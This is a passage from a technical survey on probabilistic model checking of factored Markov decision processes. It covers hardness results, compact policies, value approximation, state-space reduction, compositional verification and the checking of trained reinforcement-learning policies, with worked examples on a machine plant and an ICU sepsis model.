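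**A fixed sequence of actions.** The proof for the third row turns a logical formula into a factored model. Take the formula

$$(x_1 \lor x_2)\land(\neg x_1 \lor x_2 \lor x_3).$$

The model has a feature for each variable, one for each bracket, and one called "satisfied". Its single action sets the three variables by fair coin flips, works out each bracket from them, and makes "satisfied" true if both brackets are true. Five of the eight assignments satisfy the formula, so the action reaches the goal with probability 5/8. In general, a small model can have an action whose probability of reaching the goal equals the fraction of assignments that satisfy a formula, and deciding whether this fraction exceeds one half is PP-complete.

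Correlation is the obstacle here too. The first bracket is true with probability 3/4 and the second with probability 7/8, but because they share variables, the probability that both are true is 5/8 rather than the product, 21/32.

The result concerns exact comparison with a threshold. Simulation can quickly estimate the probability to within, say, 0.01 with high confidence, because drawing each next state from the feature tables is easy. It is hard to tell a probability barely above the threshold from one barely below it.

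**A plan with loops.** For the last row, Littman and colleagues encode a computer program's memory as features. A single action performs one step of the program, and the plan repeats this action until the program accepts its input. The process therefore reaches the goal if and only if the program accepts. The transitions are deterministic, so the difficulty comes entirely from how long and complicated a run can be.

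**Choices within a step limit.** *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk, 2001) describes a game that explains the second row. An agent sets the first variable of a formula, a coin flip sets the second, the agent sets the third, and so on. Deciding whether the agent can satisfy the formula with probability above one half is PSPACE-complete. A factored MDP can represent the game with one feature per variable and a few more to track the turn and check the formula. An algorithm can solve the game in polynomial memory by exploring one line of play at a time and reusing the same memory, but this may take exponential time.

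With no step limit (the first row), a program can solve the problem in exponential time by listing all $2^n$ states and solving the resulting linear program. A construction by Lusena and colleagues shows why exponential time may be unavoidable. In it, an agent walks backwards through a circuit of AND and OR gates, from the output towards the inputs. At an OR gate, the agent chooses which of the two incoming wires to follow, and at an AND gate, a coin flip decides. The agent can be certain of ending at an input with value 1 exactly when the circuit outputs 1. An extra feature handles NOT gates by swapping the roles of AND and OR.

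In a factored MDP, the features can hold the number of the current gate in binary. With 100 such features, a short set of tables can describe a circuit with up to $2^{100}$ gates, and evaluating circuits described in this compressed way is EXP-complete.

### Does an approximate answer help?

Lusena and colleagues also prove that approximating the best expected reward of a factored MDP to within a constant $k$ can be EXP-hard. In the circuit construction, if the circuit outputs 0, every policy has at least one path that ends badly, but this path may have an extremely small probability. The proof therefore uses a reward so large that even a tiny chance of missing it changes the expected value by more than $2k$. The reward is too large to write out in full, but a small circuit can compute any single digit.

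A probability can't exceed 1, so this proof does not apply to safety probabilities, and Lusena and colleagues note that criteria with fixed bounds behave differently. But Adi Shamir's theorem on interactive proofs, which they also use, does apply. It implies that one can construct versions of the formula game that the agent wins either almost always or almost never, and that telling these two cases apart is still PSPACE-hard. So unless P equals PSPACE, no polynomial-time algorithm can estimate the maximum risk to within 0.4 for every factored MDP with a polynomial step limit. Simulation doesn't avoid this difficulty, because one must first find the worst policy.

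These are worst-case results about models built to encode logic and computation. Model checkers routinely solve factored models with huge state spaces, as the earlier examples showed. The theorems rule out a method that always works, but they don't predict how long a particular model will take to verify.

### Good policies with no short description

*A Note on the Representational Incompatibility of Function Approximation and Factored Dynamics* (Allender, Arora and colleagues, 2002) showed that some factored MDPs probably have no compact good policy. This differs from problems such as colouring a map with three colours, where an answer can be hard to find but is easy to write down.

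The theorem depends on the standard and widely believed assumption that PSPACE is not contained in P/poly. P/poly is the class of problems that polynomial-size circuits can solve, with a separate circuit for each input length and no requirement that anyone can find these circuits efficiently. Under this assumption, there is a family of factored MDPs for which no polynomial-size circuit computes a policy that achieves even a polynomially small fraction of the best possible value for all members. The result covers decision trees, neural networks and any other representation that a polynomial-size circuit can evaluate.

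The proof uses *Arthur–Merlin games*. Arthur is a verifier with limited computing power. Merlin has unlimited computing power and tries to convince Arthur that a statement is true. Arthur flips coins, sends the results to Merlin as challenges, and then accepts or rejects. For every problem in PSPACE, there is such a game in which Merlin can always convince Arthur of a true statement and almost never of a false one.

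Allender and colleagues turn the game into a factored MDP. Each feature records one bit of Arthur's memory, and the two actions are the bits 0 and 1 that Merlin can send. Each step either delivers one of Merlin's bits, flips a coin or advances Arthur's computation. The next value of each bit depends on only a constant number of current bits, so the feature tables are small. The only reward comes when Arthur accepts, so the value of a policy is in effect a reachability probability.

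If small circuits could compute good policies for these MDPs, one of them could replace Merlin. A slightly larger circuit could then decide whether the statement is true by simulating the game many times and checking whether Arthur ever accepts. Small circuits could therefore solve every problem in PSPACE, which contradicts the assumption.

*On Polynomial Sized MDP Succinct Policies* (Liberatore, 2004) reaches a similar conclusion for optimal policies by a different route, assuming that a standard hierarchy of complexity classes does not collapse. It also shows that deciding whether a suitable policy exists becomes easier if the policy must fit within a given size, and easier still if a table of state values must fit within that size. A designer may well accept this restriction, since a controller has to fit into a real device anyway, but a verifier who has to cover every policy must also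 consider the large ones.

Even when a good policy is simple, the values of the states may not be. *Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes an MDP in which each state contains a circuit and the agent computes its gates one by one, with each attempt succeeding with probability 2/3. Very shallow circuits of polynomial size can compute the transitions, the rewards and the best action, but computing the optimal values is as hard as any problem in P. *On Representation Complexity of Model-based and Model-free Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves a related gap for a broad class of MDPs, where constant-depth circuits would need exponential size to compute the values. Both results are much weaker than the one by Allender and colleagues, because deeper circuits may still compute the values efficiently.

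### Approximate values built from small functions

Since exact values may have no compact form, planners often settle for approximate ones. Guestrin and colleagues write the value of a state as a weighted sum

$$V(x) \approx \sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i\, h_i(x),$$

where each *basis function* $h_i$ depends on only a few features. For a computer network, $h_i$ might be 1 if computer $i$ is working and 0 otherwise. A person chooses the basis functions, and the algorithm finds the weights.

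This form makes a Bellman update cheap for a given action. The expected next value of a sum is the sum of the expected next values, so the algorithm can process each basis function separately. If $h$ depends on the features $Y$, then its expected next value depends only on the parents of $Y$:

$$g(x) = \sum_{y'} P\big(y' \mid x[\mathrm{Pa}(Y)]\big)\, h(y').$$

For the idle plant, the expected next value of "machine 2 is down" is 0.1 if both machines are up, 0.3 if only machine 2 is up, and 1 if machine 2 is already down. The updated function therefore depends on two features instead of one. To stop the number of features from growing, the algorithm replaces the updated function with another weighted sum of the original basis functions, which introduces an error.

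Linear programming is one way to find the weights. The exact program has one inequality for each state and action, or $(m+1)\,2^m$ inequalities for $m$ computers. Guestrin and colleagues observe that, for each action, all $2^m$ inequalities hold exactly when the tightest one holds. Finding the tightest one means maximising a sum of functions that each depend on only a few features, which an algorithm can do by eliminating one feature at a time.

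Suppose the sum has four terms, one for each pair of neighbours in a ring of four features. The algorithm first finds the best value of one feature for each combination of its two neighbours' values, and replaces the two terms that depend on it with the result. With binary variables, the calculation takes 23 operations instead of 63. Writing the same steps as inequalities gives a much smaller linear program with the same solution. Computation grows exponentially only with the number of features that the intermediate functions combine. That number stays small for a line of machines but grows with the width of a grid. Guestrin and colleagues report experiments on problems with more than $10^{40}$ states.

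### Why the approximation does not certify safety

A close fit can still understate a risk. Suppose the plant's highest one-step risks are again 0.01, 0.1, 0.3 and 1, and the basis functions are a constant, "machine 1 is down" and "machine 2 is down". The weighted sum with the smallest maximum error is off by 0.1525 in every state, because single-machine functions cannot represent the extra risk when both machines are down. It assigns a risk of −0.1425 to the state with both machines up and only 0.8475 to total failure, where the true risk is 1 because the failure has already happened.

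Guestrin and colleagues do prove error bounds, but these rely on discounting future rewards by a factor $\gamma$ below 1. If their approximate version of policy iteration settles on a policy, the loss compared with the best policy is at most

$$\frac{2\gamma\beta}{1-\gamma},$$

where $\beta$ is the largest error in a single update. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\beta = 0.001$, the bound is 0.198, which is too loose for most safety limits. A reachability probability has no discount, and as $\gamma$ approaches 1 the bound grows without limit. Littman and colleagues note that one can convert a goal probability into a discounted reward, but that a compact model may require a discount factor exponentially close to 1.

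A more promising approach is to compute an upper bound instead of a close fit. The linear program already requires that no Bellman update raise the approximate value of any state. As with the certificates described earlier, this guarantees that the approximation is never below the true maximum. If the number of steps is limited, the verifier can use a separate weighted sum for each number of remaining steps. The bound then holds without discounting, provided that the program checks the inequalities for all states and controls rounding errors.

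The resulting bound may be too high to be useful. For the two-step risk in the plant, the best bound that the three basis functions can give is 0.19, even with different weights at each step, which is the highest probability that machine 1 is down after two steps. The true maximum is 0.0541, so if the limit were 0.06, every policy would be safe but this method could not prove it. Adding the basis function "both machines are down" makes the bound exact. But for 20 machines, the corresponding function and its expected next value both depend on all 20 features.

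The approximation can still help an operator find a policy, by choosing the action with the best approximate value in each state. Guestrin and colleagues point out that the linear program gives no general guarantee about the quality of this policy. The policy may still be good, and a model checker can test it by computing the risk in its induced chain, although that chain may have $2^n$ states.

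## Removing features and merging states before the computation

Many models contain detail that makes little or no difference to the property being verified. Removing it beforehand helps every algorithm described so far. Some reductions preserve the exact answer, while others give only bounds on it.

### Features that cannot matter

To find the relevant features, a program starts with those that the property mentions. It adds their parents under every action, then the parents of those, and so on until the set stops growing. The tables of these features refer to no features outside the set, so they form a smaller MDP and the program can delete the other features.

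In the line of 20 machines, the probability that machine 3 goes down within three steps can be computed from machines 1 to 3 alone. Machine 3 depends on machine 2, which depends on machine 1, which has no left-hand neighbour, and machines 4 to 20 influence none of these. The reduced model therefore needs 8 states instead of 1,048,576. It also needs only four of the 21 actions, namely idling and servicing machine 1, 2 or 3, because servicing any other machine has the same effect as idling in this model.

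If all machines are up at the start, the probability is highest, about 0.317, when the operator always idles, and lowest, about 0.143, when the operator always services machine 3. The full model gives the same probabilities. Its policies can also depend on the states of machines 4 to 20, but that information doesn't help an operator who already knows the states of machines 1 to 3.

Deleting a feature that has only a weak influence does not carry this guarantee. If the modeller also removed machine 1 and treated it as permanently up, the computed highest risk would be 0.314, which is too low.

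The modeller first has to drop the rule that the plant never recovers from total failure. Otherwise every serviced machine depends on all 20 machines, and a program that follows the dependency arcs deletes nothing. Dropping the rule is harmless here because total failure cannot happen before machine 3 goes down.

The conditions under which an action is available count as dependencies too. If the operator could service machine 3 only while machine 15 was up, machine 15 and all the machines to its left would be relevant.

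### Values that cannot occur

A program can delete more features when the starting state is known. Suppose machine 1 starts down and the operator has no spare parts for it. Machine 1 then stays down, so the program can delete its feature and write the higher failure probability of 0.3 into machine 2's table.

In *Structured Reachability Analysis for Markov Decision Processes*, Boutilier, Brafman and Geib (1998) give an algorithm that finds the values each feature may reach, without listing states. It starts with each feature's initial value. For every action, it finds the branches of the tree-shaped probability tables with conditions that can be satisfied by the values found so far, and adds every next value that has positive probability in those branches. It repeats this until it finds no new values.

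The algorithm records which groups of up to $K$ values cannot occur together, where $K$ is a parameter. Suppose one switch flips ten lights at once, so that only two of the 1,024 combinations are reachable. With $K=1$ the algorithm rules out nothing, because each light can be on or off. With $K=2$ it also rules out pairs of values, which is enough to find the two reachable states. If there is only enough paint for any three of four parts, the algorithm needs $K=4$ to rule out states in which all four are painted.

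For every $K$, the algorithm keeps all the states reachable from the given starting state. If $K$ is too small, the model stays larger than necessary, but the answer for that starting state is still exact. It may not hold for other starting states.

Boutilier and colleagues tested the method on a manufacturing problem with 31 binary features, or about two billion states. Following dependencies backwards removed only two features. Reachability helped much more, because when a goal is impossible, every feature that matters only to that goal can go too. From a starting state with no useful resources, the algorithm found in 0.02 seconds that no action could affect any of the goals. From another, with paint for only two parts, the results depended on $K$:

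| Combinations tracked | States left | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Single values | 524,288 | 0.04 seconds |
| Pairs | 397,312 | 3 minutes |
| Triples | 80 | 1.9 hours |

The experiments use starting states that make some goals impossible, which favours the method. When all machines in the plant are working at the start, every combination is reachable and the method removes nothing.

### Merging states that behave alike

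Even when every feature matters, some states may be interchangeable. A grouping of states is a *bisimulation* if any two states $s$ and $t$ in the same group have the same labels and, for every action $a$ available in $s$, some action $b$ available in $t$ satisfies

$$\sum_{s'\in C} P(s,a,s') = \sum_{s'\in C} P(t,b,s') \quad\text{for every group } C.$$

The same must hold with $s$ and $t$ exchanged. The *quotient* is the smaller MDP with one state per group. It satisfies the same PCTL formulas and has the same minimum and maximum probabilities as the original.

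Suppose machine 2 in the two-machine plant no longer depended on machine 1 and always failed with probability 0.1 when unserviced. The states "only 1 up" and "only 2 up" would then form one group for the property "both down". Idling in either would leave one machine up with probability 0.9. Servicing the broken machine would lead to both up with probability 0.855, one up with probability 0.14 and both down with probability 0.005. The two states would form one group even though the operator services machine 2 in one and machine 1 in the other.

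In the actual plant, idling is three times as dangerous when only machine 2 is up as when only machine 1 is up, so the two states are not equivalent and no merging is possible.

A program can find the largest possible groups by starting with one group for each combination of labels. It then splits any group whose members have different probabilities of moving to some other group, and repeats this until no group needs splitting. A model with fewer labels usually shrinks further.

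Volk and colleagues report that this reduces their board-game model by 95%, from 22,469 states to roughly 1,100. Much of the reduction is possible because the four fruit trees follow the same rules. Only the number of trees with each amount of fruit matters, so the 624 combinations of remaining fruit in an unfinished game fall into 69 groups.

On the MDP benchmarks that Baier and colleagues report, bisimulation reduced the number of states by a factor of up to 10,000. But for several models, the minimisation did not finish within 10,000 seconds and 16 GB of memory. Finding the groups of equivalent states takes polynomial time in the size of the flat model, so it can still be impractical when the flat model is very large.

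One way round this is to minimise each component before combining them. This works because replacing a component with a bisimilar one does not change the behaviour of the whole system. Baier and colleagues mention a system with 1.6 billion states and 7 billion transitions that was reduced to a very small one this way.

### Identical components

When a model contains several copies of the same component, the modeller often knows in advance which states are equivalent. *Symmetry Reduction for Probabilistic Model Checking*, by Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, considers *component symmetry*, where swapping any two of the copies leaves the system's behaviour unchanged. States that differ only by such swaps are bisimilar, so merging them gives an exact reduction.

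With $N$ components that have $M$ possible states each, the number of global states falls from

$$M^N \quad\text{to at best}\quad \binom{M+N-1}{N},$$

because only the number of components in each state matters. The saving approaches a factor of $N!$ as $M$ grows. For 20 independent machines that are either up or down, the model shrinks from 1,048,576 states to 21, one for each possible number of working machines. This is a factor of about 50,000, far below $20!$, because $M$ is only 2.

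The property must also stay the same when machines are swapped. "All machines are down" does, but "machine 3 is the last one up" singles out one machine. For that property, the modeller can track machine 3 separately and count how many of the other 19 are up, which gives 2 × 20 = 40 states. A fixed policy can also break the symmetry. If the policy always services machine 1, the machines are no longer interchangeable, even if they are physically identical.

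In the original plant, each machine depends on its left-hand neighbour, so the line has no component symmetry. Joining its ends into a ring would make it symmetric under rotations but not under arbitrary swaps. With $n$ machines, merging states that are rotations of each other reduces the number of states by at most a factor of $n$.

Kwiatkowska and colleagues implemented the reduction in PRISM using decision diagrams. The program first builds the diagram for the full model, which is often small even when the number of states is huge. It keeps one representative of each group, the state whose component values are in ascending order. It then redirects all transitions at once to the right representatives by sorting the component values.

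The table gives some of the results. The times are for checking one property, not for building the model.

| Model | States before | States after | Diagram nodes before | Diagram nodes after | Time before | Time after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network protocol, 5 stations | 17 million | 203,271 | 207,837 | 105,768 | 33 minutes | 2.2 minutes |
| Shared coin, 10 processes | 2.8 billion | 136,708 | 29,419 | 29,939 | 7.7 hours | 7 minutes |
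| Byzantine agreement, 20 processes | 9.5 × 10¹⁹ | 91 million | 13 million | 2.3 million | out of memory | 12 minutes |
| File sharing, 5 clients | 34 million | 376,992 | 12,230 | 67,764 | 29 minutes | 1.2 minutes |

The file-sharing model is a continuous-time Markov chain and the others are MDPs. Its diagram grew more than fivefold because the redirected transitions follow a less regular pattern. The check was still much faster because the number of states had fallen by a factor of about 90. Kwiatkowska and colleagues had to identify the symmetric components by hand, and a mistake there would make the answer wrong.

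### Grouping states that differ

If too few states are equivalent, a verifier can group states that merely resemble one another and compute bounds. Suppose the original two-machine plant had a single abstract state "one up" for "only 1 up" and "only 2 up". The highest risk over one step is 0.1 in the first of these and 0.3 in the second. For an operator who idles at the first of two steps, using the larger number for the whole group gives

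$$0.81 \times 0.01 + 0.18 \times 0.3 + 0.01 = 0.0721,$$

and using the smaller one gives

$$0.81 \times 0.01 + 0.18 \times 0.1 + 0.01 = 0.0361.$$

No other first action gives a higher value in either calculation, so the true maximum lies between 0.0361 and 0.0721. If the limit were 0.08, every policy would be safe and the verifier could stop. If it were 0.03, some policy would be unsafe. The actual limit of 0.05 lies between the bounds, so the verifier splits the group and obtains the exact value of 0.0541.

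This is a small instance of *game-based abstraction*, one of several methods that Baier and colleagues survey. One player makes the MDP's choices, such as which machine to service, and the other decides which of its members each group stands for. The game gives an upper bound on the maximum probability when the second player helps the first, and a lower bound when it opposes the first. The program uses differences between the choices behind the two bounds to identify which groups to split. Simpler abstractions give both kinds of choice to a single player and yield only the upper bound. They can therefore prove that a model is safe, but an apparent violation may be an artefact of the grouping.

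Merging states can greatly reduce their number if the grouping suits the model. In an example that Baier and colleagues cite, a hand-made abstraction of a queueing system reduced about $10^{278}$ states to 1.2 million and still gave the probability of reaching a target within a time limit to six decimal places.

Grouping works less well when the states in a group have different transitions. For example, if a counter can go up or down by one at each step and its values are grouped into intervals, the counter can leave an interval only from the values at its ends. The abstract state for the interval has to allow both leaving and staying at every step, so the bounds become very loose even if the risk hardly varies within the interval.

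*Magnifying-lens abstraction* avoids this by keeping the original transitions. Roy, Parker and colleagues, in *Symbolic Magnifying Lens Abstraction in Markov Decision Processes*, describe a version that uses decision diagrams:

1. The program divides the states into regions according to some of their feature values and stores a lower and an upper bound for each region.
2. It takes one region at a time and runs value iteration on the individual states inside it. For states outside, it uses the bounds of their regions.
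3. It records the lowest and highest values in the region as the new bounds, discards the individual values and moves on.
4. When the bounds stop changing, it splits every region whose bounds are too far apart and starts again.

The method therefore groups states by how similar their probabilities are. This suits models with coordinates, stock levels or other quantities that change gradually. In one test, a robot had to cross a minefield where the risk of exploding rose near each mine. The table compares the method with PRISM's purely diagram-based engine.

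| Model | States | Regions | Peak nodes, PRISM | Peak nodes, lens | Time, PRISM | Time, lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory, 10,240 items | 10.6 million | 3,363 | 240,639 | 43,563 | 7,118 s | 7,551 s |
| Minefield, 512 × 512 | 262,145 | 4,164 | 91,285 | 14,070 | 627 s | 1,493 s |
| Hotel booking, largest case | 4.2 million | 25,491 | 373,536 | 118,310 | 2,072 s | 9,971 s |
| Network addresses, 8 hosts | 552,097 | 64 | 722,224 | 49,464 | 1,307 s | 650 s |

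Memory use fell in every case, by a factor of 3 to 15, but the computation usually took longer. Roy and colleagues allowed the bounds to be 0.1 apart, which is far too wide for most safety limits. Narrower bounds would require more regions and so save less memory.

The bounds are also not strictly guaranteed, because value iteration inside each region can stop too early. Roy and colleagues acknowledge this and note that linear programming would give true bounds, but they prefer value iteration for its speed. The program returns the midpoint between the bounds, but a verifier who wants to prove that a risk is low should use the upper bound.

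### Checking components separately

All these methods still analyse the system as a whole. *Assume-guarantee reasoning* avoids combining the components. The verifier proves that one component behaves in a certain way, then assumes this when checking the next.

Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues (2010) developed rules of this kind for systems with both chance and choice in *Assume-Guarantee Verification for Probabilistic Systems*. The basic rule for two components $M_1$ and $M_2$ is

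$$\frac{M_1 \models P_{\ge p}(A) \qquad\quad M_2 \models P_{\ge p}(A) \rightarrow P_{\ge q}(G)}{M_1 \parallel M_2 \models P_{\ge q}(G)}$$

The verifier must check the statements above the line, and the one below follows from them. $M_1 \parallel M_2$ stands for the two components running together, synchronised on their shared action labels. The assumption $A$ and the guarantee $G$ are safety properties, each of which a small automaton can monitor.

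Suppose a controller can cut the power to a machine. The controller should send a warning first, and the machine always stops safely if it receives one. Without a warning, the power cut damages the machine with probability 0.3. Let $A$ be "no power cut without an earlier warning" and $G$ be "no damage".

- The verifier checks the controller alone and finds that $A$ holds with probability at least 0.9 under every policy.
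- The verifier then checks the machine alone, leaving open when warnings and power cuts arrive. In every case where $A$ holds with probability at least 0.9, damage has probability at most 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03, so $G$ holds with probability at least 0.97.

The combined system therefore avoids damage with probability at least 0.97. If each component had 10,000 states, the combined system could have 100 million. Each of the two separate checks covers only 10,000 states, multiplied by the few states of the automata.

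The second check involves two probabilities, so value iteration for a single property is not enough. Kwiatkowska and colleagues use *multi-objective model checking*, which determines whether one policy can meet several probability bounds at once. The check succeeds if it finds no policy under which $A$ has probability at least 0.9 and $G$ has probability below 0.97.

The bound the rule gives may be far from the true value. If the controller warned the machine 99% of the time, the risk of damage would be at most 0.003, but a verifier who had assumed 90% would still obtain 0.03. When the rule fails to prove a requirement, the system may be unsafe or the assumption may be too weak. Kwiatkowska and colleagues also adapt their rules to compute lower and upper bounds on the probability itself. In the journal version, Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues report case studies in which conventional verification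 of the whole system was infeasible.

Someone also has to find an assumption weak enough for the first component to satisfy and strong enough that the second needs no other. In the original method, a person writes it by hand. In *Compositional Verification of Probabilistic Systems using Learning*, Feng, Kwiatkowska and Parker generate assumptions automatically with a technique based on L*, an algorithm that constructs a finite automaton from answers to questions about which sequences it should accept. Model checking provides the answers. A bad guess wastes time but does not make the conclusion wrong, as long as the verifier carries out both checks.

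### Components with uncertain probabilities

*Compositional Reasoning for Parametric Probabilistic Automata* (Mertens, Quatmann and Katoen, 2025) extends these rules to models whose transition probabilities can be polynomials in unknown parameters, such as the rate at which a network loses messages. The aim is to prove a property for every parameter value in a given range.

The example's three components are a sender, a channel and a receiver. The sender suffers a collision with probability below 0.1. If the sender meets this bound, the channel broadcasts the message with probability at least 0.8. If the channel meets its bound, the receiver gets the message with probability at least 0.7. Applying the rule twice shows that the whole system delivers the message with probability at least 0.7. Each of the three checks must cover the full range of parameter values.

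The proof that the rules are valid must cover policies that coordinate the components of the combined system, for instance by basing the sender's next action on something that happened only in the receiver. Mertens and colleagues *project* such a policy onto each component. After each history of the sender, the projected policy picks actions with the same frequencies as the original policy, averaged over what the other components might have done. The sender's own guarantee covers every projected policy, so it also holds in the combined system.

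Mertens and colleagues add a rule for showing that a probability only rises, or only falls, as a parameter increases. Under suitable conditions, if this holds for the components, it also holds for the whole system. The verifier may then need to check only the worst value in the parameter's range.

Mertens, Quatmann and Katoen (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning for Probabilistic Automata with Uncertainty*, study models that give each transition an *uncertainty set* of possible probability distributions. An imaginary opponent picks a distribution from the set at every step. The rules remain valid if the sets are convex (they contain every mixture of their members) and the opponent may use the history when picking. The proof treats the opponent's picks as additional actions, possibly infinitely many. The rules do not carry over directly if the sets are not convex or if the opponent must always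 pick the same distribution in the same state.

They also fail for a common shortcut that combines components by multiplying the ends of probability intervals. Suppose two independent machines each fail with a probability between 0.1 and 0.2. The shortcut gives these intervals for the combined system:

| Outcome | Interval | A permitted choice |
|---|---|---|
| Both fail | 0.01 to 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Only machine 1 fails | 0.08 to 0.18 | 0.18 |
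| Only machine 2 fails | 0.08 to 0.18 | 0.14 |
| Neither fails | 0.64 to 0.81 | 0.64 |

The numbers in the last column add up to 1 and lie within their intervals, but they make machine 1 fail with probability 0.22. A verifier who had checked machine 1 separately and found a failure risk of at most 0.2 could not rely on that result in the combined model. For parametric models, the 2026 paper also presents an alternative in which the assumption is a small probabilistic model instead of a formula. Mertens and colleagues prove that a suitable assumption of this kind exists whenever a system meets its specification, although it may be no smaller than the component it replaces.

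## Checking one trained policy instead of all policies

Most of the methods described so far consider every action available in each state. When a controller already exists, verification only needs to consider the actions it chooses, and many states of the full model may never occur under those actions.

Such controllers often come from *reinforcement learning*, in which a program learns a policy by trial and error from rewards. The policy is usually a neural network that takes the features of the current state as numbers and returns an action. Nobody can tell how the network will behave by inspecting its weights. *COOL-MC* (Gross, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool of the same name that connects trained networks to the model checker Storm.

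### Building the chain

COOL-MC takes a PRISM model of the MDP, a trained policy and a PCTL formula. It builds the induced chain one state at a time:

1. It starts at the initial state.
2. It passes the state's features to the policy, which returns an action.
3. It takes the transitions for that action from the PRISM model and ignores all other actions.
4. It adds the possible next states to the chain, with their probabilities.
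5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 for each new state until no new ones appear. It does not continue past states that already settle the property, such as an unsafe state in a reachability query.
6. Storm computes the probability on the finished chain, using the algorithms for PCTL described earlier.

Earlier, the lowest two-step risk in the two-machine plant came from the policy that services whichever machine is down, and machine 1 when both are up. Under this policy, all four states can follow "both up". The tool then queries the policy in "only 1 up" and "only 2 up", and stops at "both down". The chain has 12 transitions, whereas the flat table has 28.

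The PRISM description makes this possible because its commands generate the successors of a single state on demand, so the tool never has to list the whole MDP. The network can have any architecture, since the tool uses only its answers. Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, extend the method to policies that choose at random. If the policy picks action $a$ in state $s$ with probability $\pi(a \mid s)$, the chain moves to $s'$ with probability

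$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,P(s,a,s'),$$

so it must include the successors of every action that the policy might pick.

Fixing a policy can undo the factoring, however. When the operator idles, the next value of machine 1 depends only on its current value. Under the policy above, a working machine 1 stays up with probability 0.95 if machine 2 is up but 0.9 if machine 2 is down, because the operator is then busy with machine 2. Machine 2 has therefore become a parent of machine 1. In the line of 20 machines, a network that reads all 20 features can make every machine depend on all the others.

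### What the result covers

The result is a probability for one network in one model. If the designer retrains the network, the verifier has to repeat the check.

The result also covers only the states in the chain. *COOL-MC: Verifying and Explaining RL Policies for Platelet Inventory Management* (2026) applies the tool to a blood bank that orders platelets, which keep for only a few days. The model has eight features: the weekday, the stock in each of five age groups, the pending order, and whether the next event is an order or the day's demand. The full MDP has 1,684,220 states, but the trained policy's chain has only 5,209. The probability of running out of platelets within 200 steps, or 100 days, is 0.029.

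Checking one policy takes less computation because it leaves out 99.7% of the states, so the guarantee does not cover those states. If a refrigerator broke down and left the blood bank with a stock that the policy never produces in the model, the figure of 0.029 would no longer apply. A check of all policies from all states would cover that situation if the model included the state.

Designers may also train the policy in one environment and verify it in another. Alongside the PRISM model, COOL-MC accepts environments from OpenAI Gym, a standard collection for reinforcement learning. Gross and colleagues assume no formal relation between the Gym environment and the PRISM model, so the computed probability applies only to the PRISM model.

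### When the chain stays too large

The chain shrinks more when the policy can avoid more of the model. The table compares four of the 2022 test environments with the platelet model.

| Environment | States, MDP | States, chain | Transitions, MDP | Transitions, chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 8,576 | 252 | 39,608 | 507 |
| Stock market | 14,760 | 130 | 89,506 | 377 |
| Platelets | 1,684,220 | 5,209 | 20,369,593 | 41,987 |
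| Collision avoidance, 10 × 10 | 1,077,628 | 1,000,000 | 118,595,768 | 29,256,683 |
| Collision avoidance, 12 × 12 | 3,148,444 | 2,985,984 | 359,797,152 | 89,198,366 |

In the collision environment, an agent has to avoid two moving obstacles on a grid. On the 10 × 10 grid, the agent and each obstacle can be in any of 100 places, which gives a million combinations of positions. The chain has exactly a million states, so the policy rules out none of them. But the policy removes three quarters of the transitions, which was enough for a laptop with 8 GB of memory to check the chain after Storm had run out of memory on the full MDP. The 12 × 12 chain, with 144³ states, was too large to check.

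The line of 20 machines behaves the same way. When all machines are up, any set of them can fail in one step, no matter which machine the operator services, so every policy's chain has as many states as the full model.

Building the chain usually takes much longer than checking it, because the tool has to query the network in every state. For the 11 × 11 grid, building took 3,909 seconds and checking took 314. For a model of an Atari game, building took 1,997 seconds and checking took 0.28.

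The method also requires a finite set of actions, so the modeller must divide a continuous quantity, such as a drug dose, into levels. The policy must be memoryless unless the modeller adds the relevant history to the state as extra features.

### A sepsis model with 717 states

In the sepsis study mentioned earlier, Gross could check both the full MDP and a trained policy. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. The study used an existing benchmark, ICU-Sepsis, whose creators grouped similar conditions from roughly 17,000 patient records into clusters and made each cluster a state, which loses some clinical detail. The model has 717 states, including an artificial starting state that assigns patients to other states according to their condition on arrival at the hospital. Its 25 actions combine five dose levels of intravenous fluid with five of vasopressors, drugs that raise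 blood pressure.

Checking the full MDP gives limits that no treatment policy in the model can exceed:

| Outcome | Lowest probability | Highest probability |
|---|---|---|
| Survival | 0.633 | 0.8751 |
| Survival without ever having a high organ-failure score | 0.2986 | 0.4667 |
| A high organ-failure score and high lactate at the same time | 0.2047 | 0.4145 |

"High" means in the top quarter. The gap in the first row shows how much treatment matters in the model. Some harm is unavoidable, since the probability of ever having low blood pressure is at least 0.5274 under every policy. Each number may come from a different policy, so a single policy may not achieve both the best overall survival and the best survival without organ failure.

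Gross then trained a neural network whose survival probability is 0.8751, the best possible. The network first learned to copy the optimal policy that the model checker Storm had computed. It was then trained for 25,000 episodes with a *shield*, a program that replaced any suboptimal action with an optimal one. This shows that a network can reproduce the computed policy, but not that reinforcement learning would have found it unaided.

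The policy's chain kept all 717 states but only 35,045 (31%) of the full MDP's 112,821 transitions. Since the policy keeps only one action in 25, the chosen treatments lead to many more states than the average treatment does. This may be because doctors used these treatments more often, so the records contain more of their outcomes.

The chain can also be used to check how the policy treats patients, which a survival rate alone does not show. If the tool labels each state with the action chosen there, Storm can compute that 21.6% of patients survive without ever receiving fluids or vasopressors, 54.1% at some point receive the maximum fluid dose without vasopressors, and 10.3% at some point receive the maximum dose of both.

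### Why the clinical features are only labels

Each clinical state comes with 47 measurements, such as age, blood pressure and lactate, averaged over the patients in its cluster. Gross reports that using these as variables in the PRISM model produced files of several gigabytes, and the model checkers ran out of memory before they had loaded the model. The final version therefore identifies each state only by a number.

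The features made the file larger because the data describe transitions between whole clusters. The model has no rule that gives the next blood pressure as a function of a few current measurements. Each command has to check all 47 values that identify a cluster, and each possible outcome has to set all 47 new values. In the plant, by contrast, two short tables generate every transition.

The product formula could not reproduce this model. If each of the 47 features had just two possible next values and changed independently of the others, there would be $2^{47}$, or about 140 trillion, possible next states, but the model has only 717 states. The features must therefore change together, so describing states by their features is not enough to make the dynamics factored.

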